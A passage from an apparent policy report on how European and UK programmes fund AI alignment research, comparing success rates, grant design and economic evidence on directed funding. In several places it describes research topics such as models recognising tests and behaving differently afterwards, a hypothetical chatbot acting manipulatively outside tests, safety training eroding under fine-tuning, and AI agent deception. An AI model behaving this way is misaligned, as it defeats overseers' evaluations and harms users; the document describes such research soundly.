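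| Postdoctoral Fellowships 2026 | 21,627 | about 1,740 expected | about 8% |

The European Commission's *MSCA awards €617.18 million for doctoral programmes* reports that 141 networks won funding in the 2025 call and will train around 2,115 doctoral candidates. MSCA-GLOPOL's *European Commission Announces Submission Figures for MSCA Doctoral Networks 2026 Call* (2026) reports 150 winning networks, probably because some on the reserve list were funded later.

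The biggest change was in postdoctoral fellowships, where applications rose by 64.6%, from 10,360 in 2024 to more than 17,000 in 2025, according to NKS MSC's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowship Call 2025*. The European Commission's *MSCA awards €404.3 million to postdoctoral researchers* (2026) reports a 9.6% success rate, excluding 230 ineligible applications. If applications had stayed at their 2024 level, the same 1,610 awards would have meant a success rate of about 15.5%.

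Science|Business' *Success rates for Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions are set to dip below 10%* suggests that the jump likely happened because the United States had cut science funding and cracked down on immigration, while the EU was encouraging researchers to come to Europe and advertising the fellowships widely. Nobody knows for sure how much each contributed. Applications rose another 26.7% in 2026, to the most for any call in 40 years of EU research programmes, according to the European Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2026 receives record number of 21,627 applications* (2026).

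The European Commission's *MSCA Seal of Excellence awarded to 9,847 outstanding postdoctoral researchers* (2026) reports that 9,847 fellowship proposals in the 2025 round scored at least 85 out of 100 but missed out because the budget was too small. If every winner also scored at least 85, about two thirds of the evaluated proposals reached that mark, and only one in seven of those won. With so many high scores, the outcome can depend on a few tenths of a point, so the impact score matters more than its weight suggests.

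In October 2026 the Commission added more than €210 million to the two schemes for 2026 and 2027. This raised the 2026 fellowship budget from €399 million to €434 million, according to The Brussels Times' *700 researchers get €210m in extra EU funding to build careers* (2026). The table's estimate of 1,740 fellowships assumes that the average cost stays the same. The 2026 increase pays for about 140 more fellows, but applications rose by 4,561 from the year before.

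The number of fellowships depends on the budget, and extra applicants mainly change who gets them, so there won't necessarily be fewer fellows in AI safety. As at the ERC, a panel that receives more proposals gets more money, but none of it is reserved for safety.

*Doctoral Networks* (Marçal, 2026) gives the 2024 results for each of the eight panels. Information science and engineering, the natural panel for most AI research, accounted for 56 of the 149 funded networks, with a success rate of 10.8%. Mathematics accounted for one, with a success rate of 5.9%, which implies about 17 proposals. A consortium in pure learning theory applying to the mathematics panel would therefore have been competing for very little money.

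### alignAI

alignAI began on 1 September 2024 and will end on 31 August 2028. The Technical University of Munich leads it, with universities in Denmark, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Israel, the Swiss research institute Idiap, and the public authority that runs Copenhagen's hospitals. The other partners are the publishers DPG Media and ESH Médias, the data company Datacation, and Fujitsu, according to Idiap's project page.

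Nine of the 17 doctoral candidates work on practical uses of language models in education, mental health and news. In each area, the network "twins" candidates from the social sciences and humanities with those from technical fields, according to CORDIS. The other eight work on questions that apply to all three areas.

The candidates met in Munich in May 2025 and drew up a first plan for each use, which IEAI describes:

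- The mental-health group planned a chatbot to help parents find care for children who may have a mental illness. It would look up relevant documents before answering.
- The education group planned a game to teach schoolchildren digital skills and ethics, and wanted to design it together with the people who would use it.
- The news group planned a personal news assistant, and studied the AI-generated edition of the Italian newspaper *Il Foglio* to see what could go wrong.

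In an interview with IEAI, Simay Toplu, a psychologist in the mental-health group, describes the work as "quality-checking a digital therapist". A chatbot can sound caring and still give bad advice. Toplu also asks whether someone who confides in a chatbot at two in the morning is getting help or becoming emotionally dependent on it. A test that counts only correct answers would not detect that dependence, because each reply could be accurate while the user gradually stops talking to friends.

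For alignAI, aligning a model means finding out which human values matter in a given setting and building them into the system. A panel at the Munich meeting concluded that values are plural and depend on context. For example, a news assistant might leave out politics for a reader who wants only sport, but an editor may think every reader should see the election results, and training the model more accurately won't settle that disagreement.

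The candidates also practised handling such conflicts. In one exercise they played social workers, police, software developers and survivors' groups who had to decide how readily an AI system should flag possible cases of child abuse. Flagging cases more readily means missing fewer children in danger but investigating more innocent families. Another candidate, Julia Li, studies what researchers mean by "values" and has produced a framework of how their meanings differ, according to IEAI.

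The network's papers so far are varied. *Gradual Voluntary Participation* (2026) is about how much say journalists should have when their employer introduces AI. The researchers interviewed people at an independent local newsroom in continental Europe. The staff cared less about having a formal chance to take part than about being able to influence the decision, understand the system and hold somebody responsible. For example, if an editor calls a meeting about a new headline-writing tool after signing the contract, the staff have been consulted but have no real influence.

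The paper organises these findings in a matrix with two dimensions, how deep in the organisation people take part and how many of them do, and adds five principles for newsrooms. Its interviews come from only one newsroom, so it is better evidence of what can matter to journalists than of how common these views are.

Idiap's *Publications of project AlignAI* also lists a paper on the kinds of questions that appear in news articles and one on why a model's safety training can break down after further training. The second is much closer to what developers of large models worry about. For example, a company might train a chatbot that refuses to help with crimes on its customer emails and find that it now refuses less often. A 2025 paper on the list is about improving a model's reasoning by generating several answers and choosing among them. This is mainly a way to make models more capable, so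 AlignAI doesn't produce only safety research.

### Alignment with values and loss of control

Researchers who worry about losing control of AI use "alignment" differently. In February 2026 the British government funded three research leaders in Tübingen, Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping, through the Alignment Project. They will study whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026). A model that can tell might behave well in every test and differently afterwards.

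The two groups would worry about different faults in a mental-health chatbot. Suppose its owner trains it to keep people talking for as long as possible, and it does. The owner fully controls the chatbot, but it is misaligned in alignAI's sense because it makes lonely people dependent. Suppose another chatbot answers thoughtfully whenever it detects a test and manipulatively the rest of the time. Better agreement about values would not fix it, since the developers already knew what they wanted.

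*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) found very little basic work on which values a language model should have. The candidates it lists include truthfulness, human rights and *corrigibility*, which roughly means staying under human control by letting people correct the system or switch it off. Li's research for alignAI has since taken up part of the question of what values mean in this field.

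After choosing corrigibility as a value, developers still have to get it into the model and check that it is there, and these are the steps that worry people concerned about loss of control. alignAI's experience with journalists and parents could help developers choose the value, but would probably help less with checking whether the model has it.

The two kinds of research also depend on each other. If a chatbot can recognise Toplu's quality checks as tests, good results from them may be worthless, so the Tübingen group's findings are of practical interest to alignAI. A model that behaves the same in and out of tests can still harm people if nobody has thought about what it should do. It is reasonable to count alignAI as alignment research, but a funder who wants to prevent loss of control shouldn't assume that all 17 alignAI candidates are working on that.

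### Power grids and industrial AI

Other MSCA projects study a safety property without calling it alignment. For example, TRUST-ML, Samuel Chevalier's postdoctoral fellowship in Denmark from the 2021 call, is about neural networks that help run power grids. Wind and solar power vary with the weather, and a neural network could adjust the rest of the grid faster than older methods. But a wrong decision could overload a line, so the operator needs to know how bad the network's worst decision could be.

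CORDIS's *Steps towards trustworthy machine learning* describes a plan to assess these networks' performance, robustness and interpretability through convex optimisation. Roughly, a problem is convex if any solution that small changes can't improve is the best one overall, which makes the problem much easier to solve. Problems involving neural networks usually lack this property. Researchers can *relax* such a problem by replacing it with a convex one that allows every possibility in the original and some that the original rules out. Like an interval bound, the answer is quick to compute but may be too pessimistic.

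Chevalier planned an exact version of the approach to verify networks, including groups of systems that learn by trial and error, and a relaxed version to give worst-case guarantees for networks that keep learning while in use. The proposal says the approach would be both exact and scalable, which is ambitious because exact verification can take exponential time.

The proposal begins with the need to cut carbon emissions and coming EU rules on AI in safety-critical systems. An ERC panel would give no credit for either, but MSCA evaluators can count both under impact. Chevalier came to Denmark from MIT with advanced training in power systems, and the fellowship provided advisers in power, optimisation and machine learning. This is a good use of a training grant, because verifying a neural network for a power grid requires knowledge of both.

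The doctoral network TUAI is closer to industry. It has €3.36 million for 13 doctoral candidates from October 2024 to September 2028, or about €258,000 each. It is in grade 2 because its full title includes a "transparent, open and explainable perspective" on AI, but only one of its four research areas covers trustworthiness, together with sustainability. The others are time series, combining data from several sensors, and federated learning, in which organisations train a shared model without pooling their data.

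TUAI's candidates test their ideas on commercial applications, and its partners include a division of the car supplier Continental that works on self-driving vehicles. Someone who learns to explain why a car's sensors disagree could well make cars safer. It is less clear how much that experience would help with large language models. A candidate who works mainly on factory data may do little safety research.

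### Do the trainees stay in safety research?

The MSCA can bring new people to alignment. Toplu's two earlier theses were about how social media affect people, and alignAI gave her a reason to turn to AI. For a candidate, a doctoral network resembles a directed call, because the consortium chooses the topic before it recruits. It can therefore attract a psychologist who would never have written a proposal on language models. However, Toplu's account comes from an article celebrating the MSCA's 30th anniversary, and participants seldom criticise their projects in such articles.

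The MSCA isn't designed to keep the people it trains in their research field. Evaluators reward plans that improve candidates' job prospects, including outside universities. If an alignAI graduate goes on to manage software projects for a publisher, the MSCA can count that as a success, even though the number of alignment researchers hasn't grown.

The Commission will eventually have some evidence, because everyone a network recruits must complete a questionnaire at the end of the training and another two years later. Most of alignAI's candidates will be due to complete the second in 2030. The answers will be useful here only if they show what people work on as well as whether they have a job. It would also help to know what similar applicants did after being rejected, because some of alignAI's candidates might have gone into alignment anyway.

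More immediately, mobility helps researchers start collaborations. Li spent time in Eindhoven with philosophers of technology and works closely with candidates in Lausanne on combining philosophy and social science with technical methods. Li says these collaborations would have been hard to start alone. Global Fellowships allow longer moves, and 96 of the 164 awarded in the 2025 round were for research in the United States. Their success rate was about 13%, compared with 9% for European Fellowships, so a European researcher applying to learn from an American safety group has somewhat better odds than one applying to stay in Europe.

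The same mobility rule also excludes suitable people, and in a small field that can include the person who already knows the subject and the team. Someone who has just finished a two-year master's degree in Munich can't take alignAI's post there, though they could apply for the one in Eindhoven. A researcher who has worked on alignment in London for the past two years can't hold a European Fellowship at a British university.

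Time is another limit, because a network's four years include recruitment. If an alignAI candidate left and the replacement started in January 2027, only 20 months would remain, too few for most doctorates. A postdoctoral fellow usually has two years at most and may need to start looking for the next job after one.

A topic can also become outdated before the candidates finish. alignAI won its grant in the 2023 call, when ChatGPT was new, and its candidates first met as a group in May 2025. The last of them may finish in 2028, about five years after the consortium wrote the proposal. Questions about whose values a chatbot should follow will probably still matter then, but a candidate planning to study the faults of a 2023 model would have had to change plans.

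Networks also take a lot of work to set up. A fellowship proposal is ten pages, while a network's can run to 34. According to Marçal, the Commission advises consortia to have six to nine main partners. Each must recruit at least one candidate, and no country can receive more than 40% of the money. A proposal that scores below 80 can't be resubmitted the following year, and the Commission checks for disguised resubmissions when at least 70% of the recruiting partners are the same.

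If eight partners each spend two weeks on a proposal and one proposal in 13 wins, applicants spend about four years of working time for each network funded. A university with a large research office can spare the time to apply. A small alignment group would find it much harder and may do better to join somebody else's consortium, though it would have less say over the topic.

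## Free choice and directed calls compared on the evidence

A small alignment group that can't form its own MSCA consortium can also apply to the ERC or to directed competitions. The directed competitions differ from each other almost as much as they differ from the ERC.

### Three competitions

The Alignment Project sets a broad problem and lets applicants choose the method. "Explainable and Robust AI" is a 2024 call from the part of Horizon Europe where the European Commission picks the topics. The table compares both with the ERC's 2026 Starting Grants. Its figures come from the European Research Council, UK AISI and *Explainable and Robust AI (AI Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)*, a page by Ideal-ist, a network of advisers on EU digital funding.

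| | ERC Starting Grants 2026 | Alignment Project | Explainable and Robust AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | The applicant | The funder sets two broad questions, and applicants choose the method | The Commission sets the outcomes and suggests methods |
| Average grant | €705 million ÷ 421 = €1.67 million | £27 million ÷ 60 = £450,000 | €7.5 million, fixed in the call |
| Length | Up to 5 years | 6 to 24 months, 1 year by default | Not fixed in the call |
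| Success rate | 421 ÷ 4,807 = 8.8% | 60 ÷ 800 = 7.5% at most | 3 ÷ 131 = 2.3% |
| Deadline to result | More than 10 months | About 5 months | About 3 months planned, 5 at most |
| Required outcome | None set in advance | Agreed milestones and outputs | More robust or more explainable AI, tested in a laboratory or in realistic conditions |

The ERC column leaves out the 37 winners added in November, and its waiting time comes from the timetable for the 2027 round.

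The Alignment Project's grants are shorter than Starting Grants but similar in size per year. An average Starting Grant is about €335,000 a year over five years. An average Alignment Project grant is £450,000 a year if the work takes the default one year, or £225,000 a year if it takes two. The EU consortium grants are much larger, but the partners have to share them. Ten partners would each get €250,000 a year over three years.

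The success rates are hard to compare because some applications take much more work than others. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limited an expression of interest to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the deliverables and 200 on the budget. Some of the 800 or more applicants probably spent little more than a day on theirs. The institute shortlisted 101 of them for a full application and funded 60, or 59% of the shortlist.

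Applicants to the EU call had to write a full proposal of up to 45 pages at the start. If all 131 proposals had reached that limit, they would have totalled about 5,900 pages for three grants. The 92 proposals that passed the quality threshold requested €673 million in total, about 45 times the planned budget of €15 million.

Every funded proposal scored 15 out of 15. Fourteen proposals scored at least 14, and most of them were rejected. A consortium would have missed out if the evaluators had deducted even half a point because its method might not work. A directed call this competitive is probably a worse place for a risky idea than the ERC.

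The Alignment Project was also slower than planned. Its deadline was 10 September 2025, and the institute aimed to decide between 5 and 19 November. CIFAR (2026), a Canadian research organisation that backs the project, announced its share of the awards on 19 February. Winners may have heard earlier, but even the announcement came in about half the time the ERC takes.

### Outcomes set in advance

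According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, the Alignment Project's two questions are how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. An economist, a physicist and a computer scientist could all propose work on these. The restrictions come later, since according to *How to apply*, the Institute pays grantees monthly in arrears if they submit reports on their milestones, and checks the final report to see whether they have achieved all the agreed outcomes.

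Agreeing milestones with the funder is a sensible way to look after public money, but it can be awkward when research produces a surprise. Suppose a team has promised a test for hidden goals by month six, and discovers in month three that models behave too erratically for any such test to work. The discovery may be worth more than the test, but the team has to agree a new milestone before pursuing it. An ERC investigator in the same position could simply follow it up.

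The funders also have their own interests. OpenAI provides £5.6 million of the £27 million, about a fifth, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria. A company might well prefer research that makes its products easier to control over research that shows they should not be on sale, a problem the ERC doesn't have. The list of funded projects isn't enough to tell whether such a preference affected the selection.

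The EU call is more prescriptive. Its official text, CORDIS's *Explainable and Robust AI (AI Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)*, calls for AI systems that are either more robust and reliable or easier to explain, and that can recognise the limits of the conditions in which they work. Consortia must include experts on the sectors where they will test their methods, measure their progress with indicators, and share results through an EU platform.

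They must also move up a scale of *technology readiness levels*, which the EU uses to describe how close a technology is to everyday use. Projects under this call should start at level 2 or 3 and reach level 4 or 5. *Explainable & Robust AI*, Dham's presentation for the EU Delegation to India, defines these levels. The example in the right-hand column is a made-up hospital program that warns doctors when a case is unlike any in its training data.

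| Level | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Someone has formulated a concept | A way to measure how unfamiliar a case is |
| 3 | An experiment supports the concept | The measure picks out unfamiliar scans in a small dataset |
| 4 | The technology works in a laboratory | A prototype gives correct warnings on stored hospital data |
| 5 | The technology works in a relevant environment | The prototype gives correct warnings under hospital conditions |

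This scale favours applied work because a project has to end with something that functions. Hahn and Rofin's theorem on parity explains why a kind of network fails, and further work could not turn the theorem into a prototype. A consortium could still include a theorist, since under the call, progress should come from "foundational AI and machine learning research". But the theorist's partners would have to build and test a system, and the evaluators would expect most of the effort to go into that.

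In *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026), the EU agency HaDEA describes six projects it manages in Horizon Europe's digital programme. They may not come from this call, but they give an idea of its results. Each will test its work in three to seven areas. AIXPERT, for example, is building a platform to make AI systems explainable and will apply it in healthcare, recruitment, manufacturing, education and the creative industries. None of the descriptions mentions deception or loss of control.

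ERC projects can easily miss the advantages of testing in real settings. A warning that works in a laboratory is useless if it goes off so often that doctors start to ignore it. But someone has to think of the warning first, and a call that starts at level 2 leaves that step to other funders.

### What a five-year plan is worth

Applicants for the 2026 Starting Grants wrote their proposals in late 2025. Many of the funded projects will run until about 2031, while AI developers replace their models within months.

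How much this matters depends on how quickly the questions age. Suppose that half of all questions of some type lose their point every h years. The share that still matters after t years is then

2^(−t/h).

A contract for a Starting Grant takes about 14 months from the deadline, so the middle of a five-year project comes 44 months after the proposal. The middle of a one-year Alignment Project grant comes after about 11 months. With two invented half-lives, the formula gives:

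| Moment | Questions about current models (h = 1 year) | Foundational questions (h = 10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of an Alignment Project grant | 53% | 94% |
| Start of an ERC project | 45% | 92% |
| Middle of an ERC project | 8% | 78% |

The usual reply to the objection is that a five-year plan is almost worthless for questions that go out of date this quickly, but loses little on foundational ones. This reply has some merit. Katz and colleagues' 2017 proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete still applies to every new verifier. But a result can become less useful while remaining true. The theorem on parity matters less now that language models can write out intermediate steps, so a researcher who wants lasting results has to guess which features of today's systems will survive.

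ERC investigators can also depart from their plan, as Katz did. The proposal mostly shows how the applicant thinks, so it does less harm when outdated than a list of milestones does.

Research on freely chosen topics can also extend to current models without anyone planning it from above. An ERC grant called "Numerical Analysis for Stable AI" supports Andreas Grivas, who co-wrote *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026). Numerical analysis, the study of how to calculate with approximate numbers, is much older than language models. Other co-authors had money from American agencies, including through a programme of the intelligence community's research agency, so the paper can't be credited to the ERC alone.

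Researchers with directed funding can respond quickly too. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) appeared in September, seven months after the Alignment Project announced its grants, and acknowledges funding from the project and from Coefficient Giving. Midtraining is a stage between a model's initial training on general text and its final tuning, and developers can use it to encourage good behaviour. The paper cites work that OpenAI published in March 2026 and Anthropic published in May, which nobody could have cited in a proposal written in September 2025. The researchers also used AI to develop ideas and run experiments, so their methods might also have been hard to plan five years ahead.

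Foundational research ages slowly, which is a good reason to fund it, but it doesn't need free choice of topic. The Alignment Project paid Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford to study a training method whose results should be easier to predict. It also funds Yonatan Kahn, a Toronto physicist who plans to use simulated particle-physics data to study how models learn. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist who advises the project, argues on UK AISI's site that provable guarantees suit problems where a solution has to withstand "optimization pressure", such as a system that keeps getting better at finding loopholes.

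### Long grants and freedom to fail

The best-known study of long, flexible grants, *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), compared two groups of successful American life scientists. One group worked for the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder that appoints researchers for five years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. The other relied mainly on project grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research funder. These grants had shorter review cycles and were harder to renew after a failure.

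HHMI picks outstanding scientists, so a simple comparison would make its grants look more effective than they are. The economists therefore compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled HHMI investigators and tracked how each group's work changed over time.

HHMI investigators published an estimated 39% more papers than they would have as comparable NIH-funded scientists, and 96% more papers among the most cited 1% in their field. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before the appointment. The share of their papers that did this badly therefore stayed about the same, while the share in the top 1% rose. HHMI investigators also moved into new topics more often.

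This is good evidence for patient funding but much weaker evidence about free choice of topic, because most of the NIH-funded scientists had also chosen their own topics. They differed from the HHMI investigators in how long their funding lasted, how their funder treated failure, and probably how much money and prestige they had. A funder could get the same benefits by appointing people for ten years to work on alignment.

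The ERC falls in between. Its grants last as long as an HHMI appointment, and it lets investigators change direction. But its panels judge a project as well as a person, and Starting Grants are not renewable. Veugelers and colleagues found that ERC grants had no significant effect on established researchers' risk-taking, which is another reason not to expect the full HHMI effect.

Some of the benefit may not carry over to machine learning. A biologist whose mice don't develop the expected disease can lose two years, so a three-year grant allows one such failure. An experiment on a small language model may take a weekend, so a researcher can fail many times within a one-year grant. Access to computing may limit this work more than time does. A theorist trying to prove something new about learning is more like the biologist, because the proof could take years or turn out to be impossible.

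### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Directed funding depends on scientists being willing to move to the problem the funder has named. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, estimated how much money it takes to get them to move, using NIH calls that each reserved about $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as childhood brain tumours. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers 2019) summarises the study.

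Myers had to separate the appeal of the money from that of the topic. A computer measured how similar the text of each call was to scientists' earlier publications. Myers then looked at who applied, allowing for the extra competitors that a large or popular call attracts. Changing topic must be easy for scientists if they often apply to calls far from their own work when the sums are large, and hard if they mostly apply to calls close to their work whatever the sum.

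It was expensive. The *elasticity of science*, as Myers calls it, is

(percentage change in topic) ÷ (percentage change in expected funding).

Myers (2023), in *The Economics of Science*, a set of lecture slides, puts the elasticity of a scientist's topic with respect to funding at about 0.1, so doubling the money moves the topic by only about 10%. A 30% change, common in practice, would take about 300% more money, or four times the original sum. Myers estimates that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to make a change of that size. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) likewise concludes that similarity to a scientist's past work influenced the decision to apply much more than money did.

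By this standard, the Alignment Project's average grant of £450,000 should not lead researchers to change topics much. Applicants also had to allow for the chance of rejection, and £27 million divided among 800 applications is about £34,000 each. The call should mainly attract people whose work is already close to alignment.

Some of the funded projects fit this prediction. Silverstein had already helped to develop the training method that the Stanford project will test, and Bergemann's team is applying economic theory it already knew. Both are applying familiar methods to a new problem. This may be a small move in Myers's terms, but it is what AISI wanted, because economists are more useful to alignment when they apply economics than when they work as novice programmers.

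Changing topic is probably cheaper in AI than in biology. Myers mentions in the online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science* that a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. A learning theorist who turns to alignment needs little new equipment, and AISI offers computing to those who need it. A new field still takes time to learn, and someone known for work on robot control may have to build a new reputation. Even so, the $4 million figure is probably too high for much alignment research, though nobody has made the same estimate for computer scientists.

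Myers also tested whether the money changed what scientists did. Because budgets were limited, some applicants won while others with equally good proposals lost. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Myers reported in a 2019 summary that both effects faded after four to five years, but described the change of direction as persistent in the 2023 slides. Even a four-year effect would be useful to someone who expects very capable AI within a decade. But Alignment Project grants last two years at most, so their effects could fade sooner.

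*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) gives little support to the fear that directed research is worse. Myers found that more productive scientists applied for the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the grants' extra cost. According to the slides, these grants led to at least as many publications as open ones, though a publication count can't show whether the directed work was as original.

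Myers also quotes Thomas Insel, then head of the NIH's mental health institute, who wanted to use directed calls to support "high-risk science that may suffer in peer review of unsolicited applications". Leptin argues nearly the opposite, that free choice protects risky ideas. The evidence that ERC panels tend to favour applicants with less novel records fits better with Insel's view, while the EU call's perfect cut-off score fits better with Leptin's. How a funder selects proposals seems to matter more for risk than whether it names the topic.

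Myers's slides also cite a 2019 study in which Azoulay and others found that half of the patents resulting from extra NIH money were for diseases other than the intended one. This supports Leptin's view that nobody can plan where research will be useful. It also means that a funder who names a disease shouldn't expect all the benefits to be for that disease.

The other result is a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu of why free choice can leave gaps. A scientist divides time between a technology that people already want and one that they may want later. Let p be the chance that demand switches to the later technology, and v the chance that a competitor overtakes the scientist first. For an equally large improvement, the rewards are proportional to

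1 + (1 − v)(1 − p) for the current technology, and (1 − v)p for the later one.

If p is 50% and there are no competitors, work on the current technology pays three times as well as work on the later one. If v is 80%, it pays 11 times as well, because somebody else will probably have taken over by the time the later technology is in demand. Society loses much less from such a takeover, since competitors build on the earlier work. If each improvement doubles a technology's quality, the current technology is then only about twice as valuable to society as the later one.

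Methods for controlling AI systems that don't exist yet are a fairly good example of the later technology. Under the model, directed funders therefore have a reason to pay for them even if researchers are well informed and choose sensibly. But scientists don't always follow the rewards. Some stay in an unfashionable field because leaving would be too hard, and the field may later prove important, as neural networks did after the AI winters. The difficulty of switching fields makes directed calls expensive, but it also helps keep research varied.

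### European researchers who took directed money

The Alignment Project's grant to Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping in Tübingen is an example of what directed money does for people who already work on safety. It pays for five researchers to work full time for two years on models that recognise when they are being tested, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen. The group plans to publish datasets, measurement tools and recipes for training "model organisms", which are models with a deliberate fault that other researchers can study. An ERC panel might consider some of this work more useful than ground-breaking.

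The institute says the project will advance six of the funder's priority areas. The applicants may have fitted their plans to the headings, or the headings may just be broad. The grant did not introduce the three to safety. Geiping's group was already working on it, and Andriushchenko set up a group on AI safety and alignment in September 2025, months before the award. The money probably affected the amount of work more than the choice of topic.

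Andriushchenko also has $1 million from Coefficient Giving, according to the ELLIS Institute's *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving*. Thilo Hagendorff, who leads an AI safety group in Stuttgart, has money from two directed funders, Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences. The University of Stuttgart's *IRIS3D Group Leader, Dr. Hagendorff, Receives Funding for Research on AI Safety* (2026) reports that they are paying for research on deception by AI agents and on whether reasoning models detect that they are being tested. Three funders have therefore backed closely related work in two cities less than an hour apart. This may be useful replication, or it may be a sign that funders who specify research problems tend to choose the same ones.

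None of these announcements mentions an ERC grant, but some of the four may still hold one. The announcements also don't show that the ERC refused them, since they may never have applied. Andriushchenko finished a doctorate in 2024 and was probably too junior for the 2026 Starting Grants. A researcher can also hold both kinds of funding, since a Starting Grant takes up only half of an investigator's working time.

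Alex Smolin, an economist in Toulouse, is a better example of someone new whom a call may have brought in. He and Piotr Dworczak of Northwestern University won an Alignment Project grant for research on misalignment, robustness and trust between people and AI, according to TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026). An announcement can't show whether they would have done this research anyway.

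### Which claims hold up

The best-supported argument for free choice is that researchers do better work when they have time and are allowed to fail. The HHMI study is strong evidence for this in biology, but it supports long grants in general, which a directed programme could also offer.

The EU call itself gives some support to the claim that officials are bad at predicting research needs. The Commission had planned an earlier version with a budget of €30 million and a deadline in March 2024, according to ASSETs+'s *Explainable and Robust AI*, but cancelled it before it opened, according to Ideal-ist's *HORIZON-CL4-2024-HUMAN-01-06*. The replacement had half the money and a deadline six months later, and its text cites the rapid growth of generative AI as a reason for urgency. The Commission adapted, but an ERC applicant could have proposed work on generative AI without waiting for a new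 call. This argument is weaker against the Alignment Project, whose questions come from people who do the research.

The evidence is weaker for the claim that enough researchers will turn to urgent problems on their own. They have done so for robustness and interpretability. But in 2026 PE6 funded only one project with "alignment" in its title, while the Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications in six weeks. The comparison is unfair in some ways, because the Alignment Project was open to applicants worldwide and required much less paperwork. Still, it is hard to believe that the ERC's winners represent all the researchers who would like to work on alignment.

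Myers's study supports the claim that directed funding changes what scientists work on, at least for a few years. It also suggests that the change is usually small and expensive. Directed funding was faster in both competitions here, though the Alignment Project missed its own target by about three months.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that directed calls produce alignment research that would not otherwise exist. The Tübingen and Stuttgart groups were already working on safety, and the economists might have become interested in AI without a call. The 800 applications show that researchers want the money, but some applicants would have done similar research with other funding.

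A grant's length and its topic can be set separately, though much of the dispute pairs long grants with free research and short ones with directed research. None of the three competitions offers a five-year grant that is reserved for alignment research and lets the researcher abandon the original plan, and neither the HHMI study nor Myers's gives a reason to think that such a grant would work badly.
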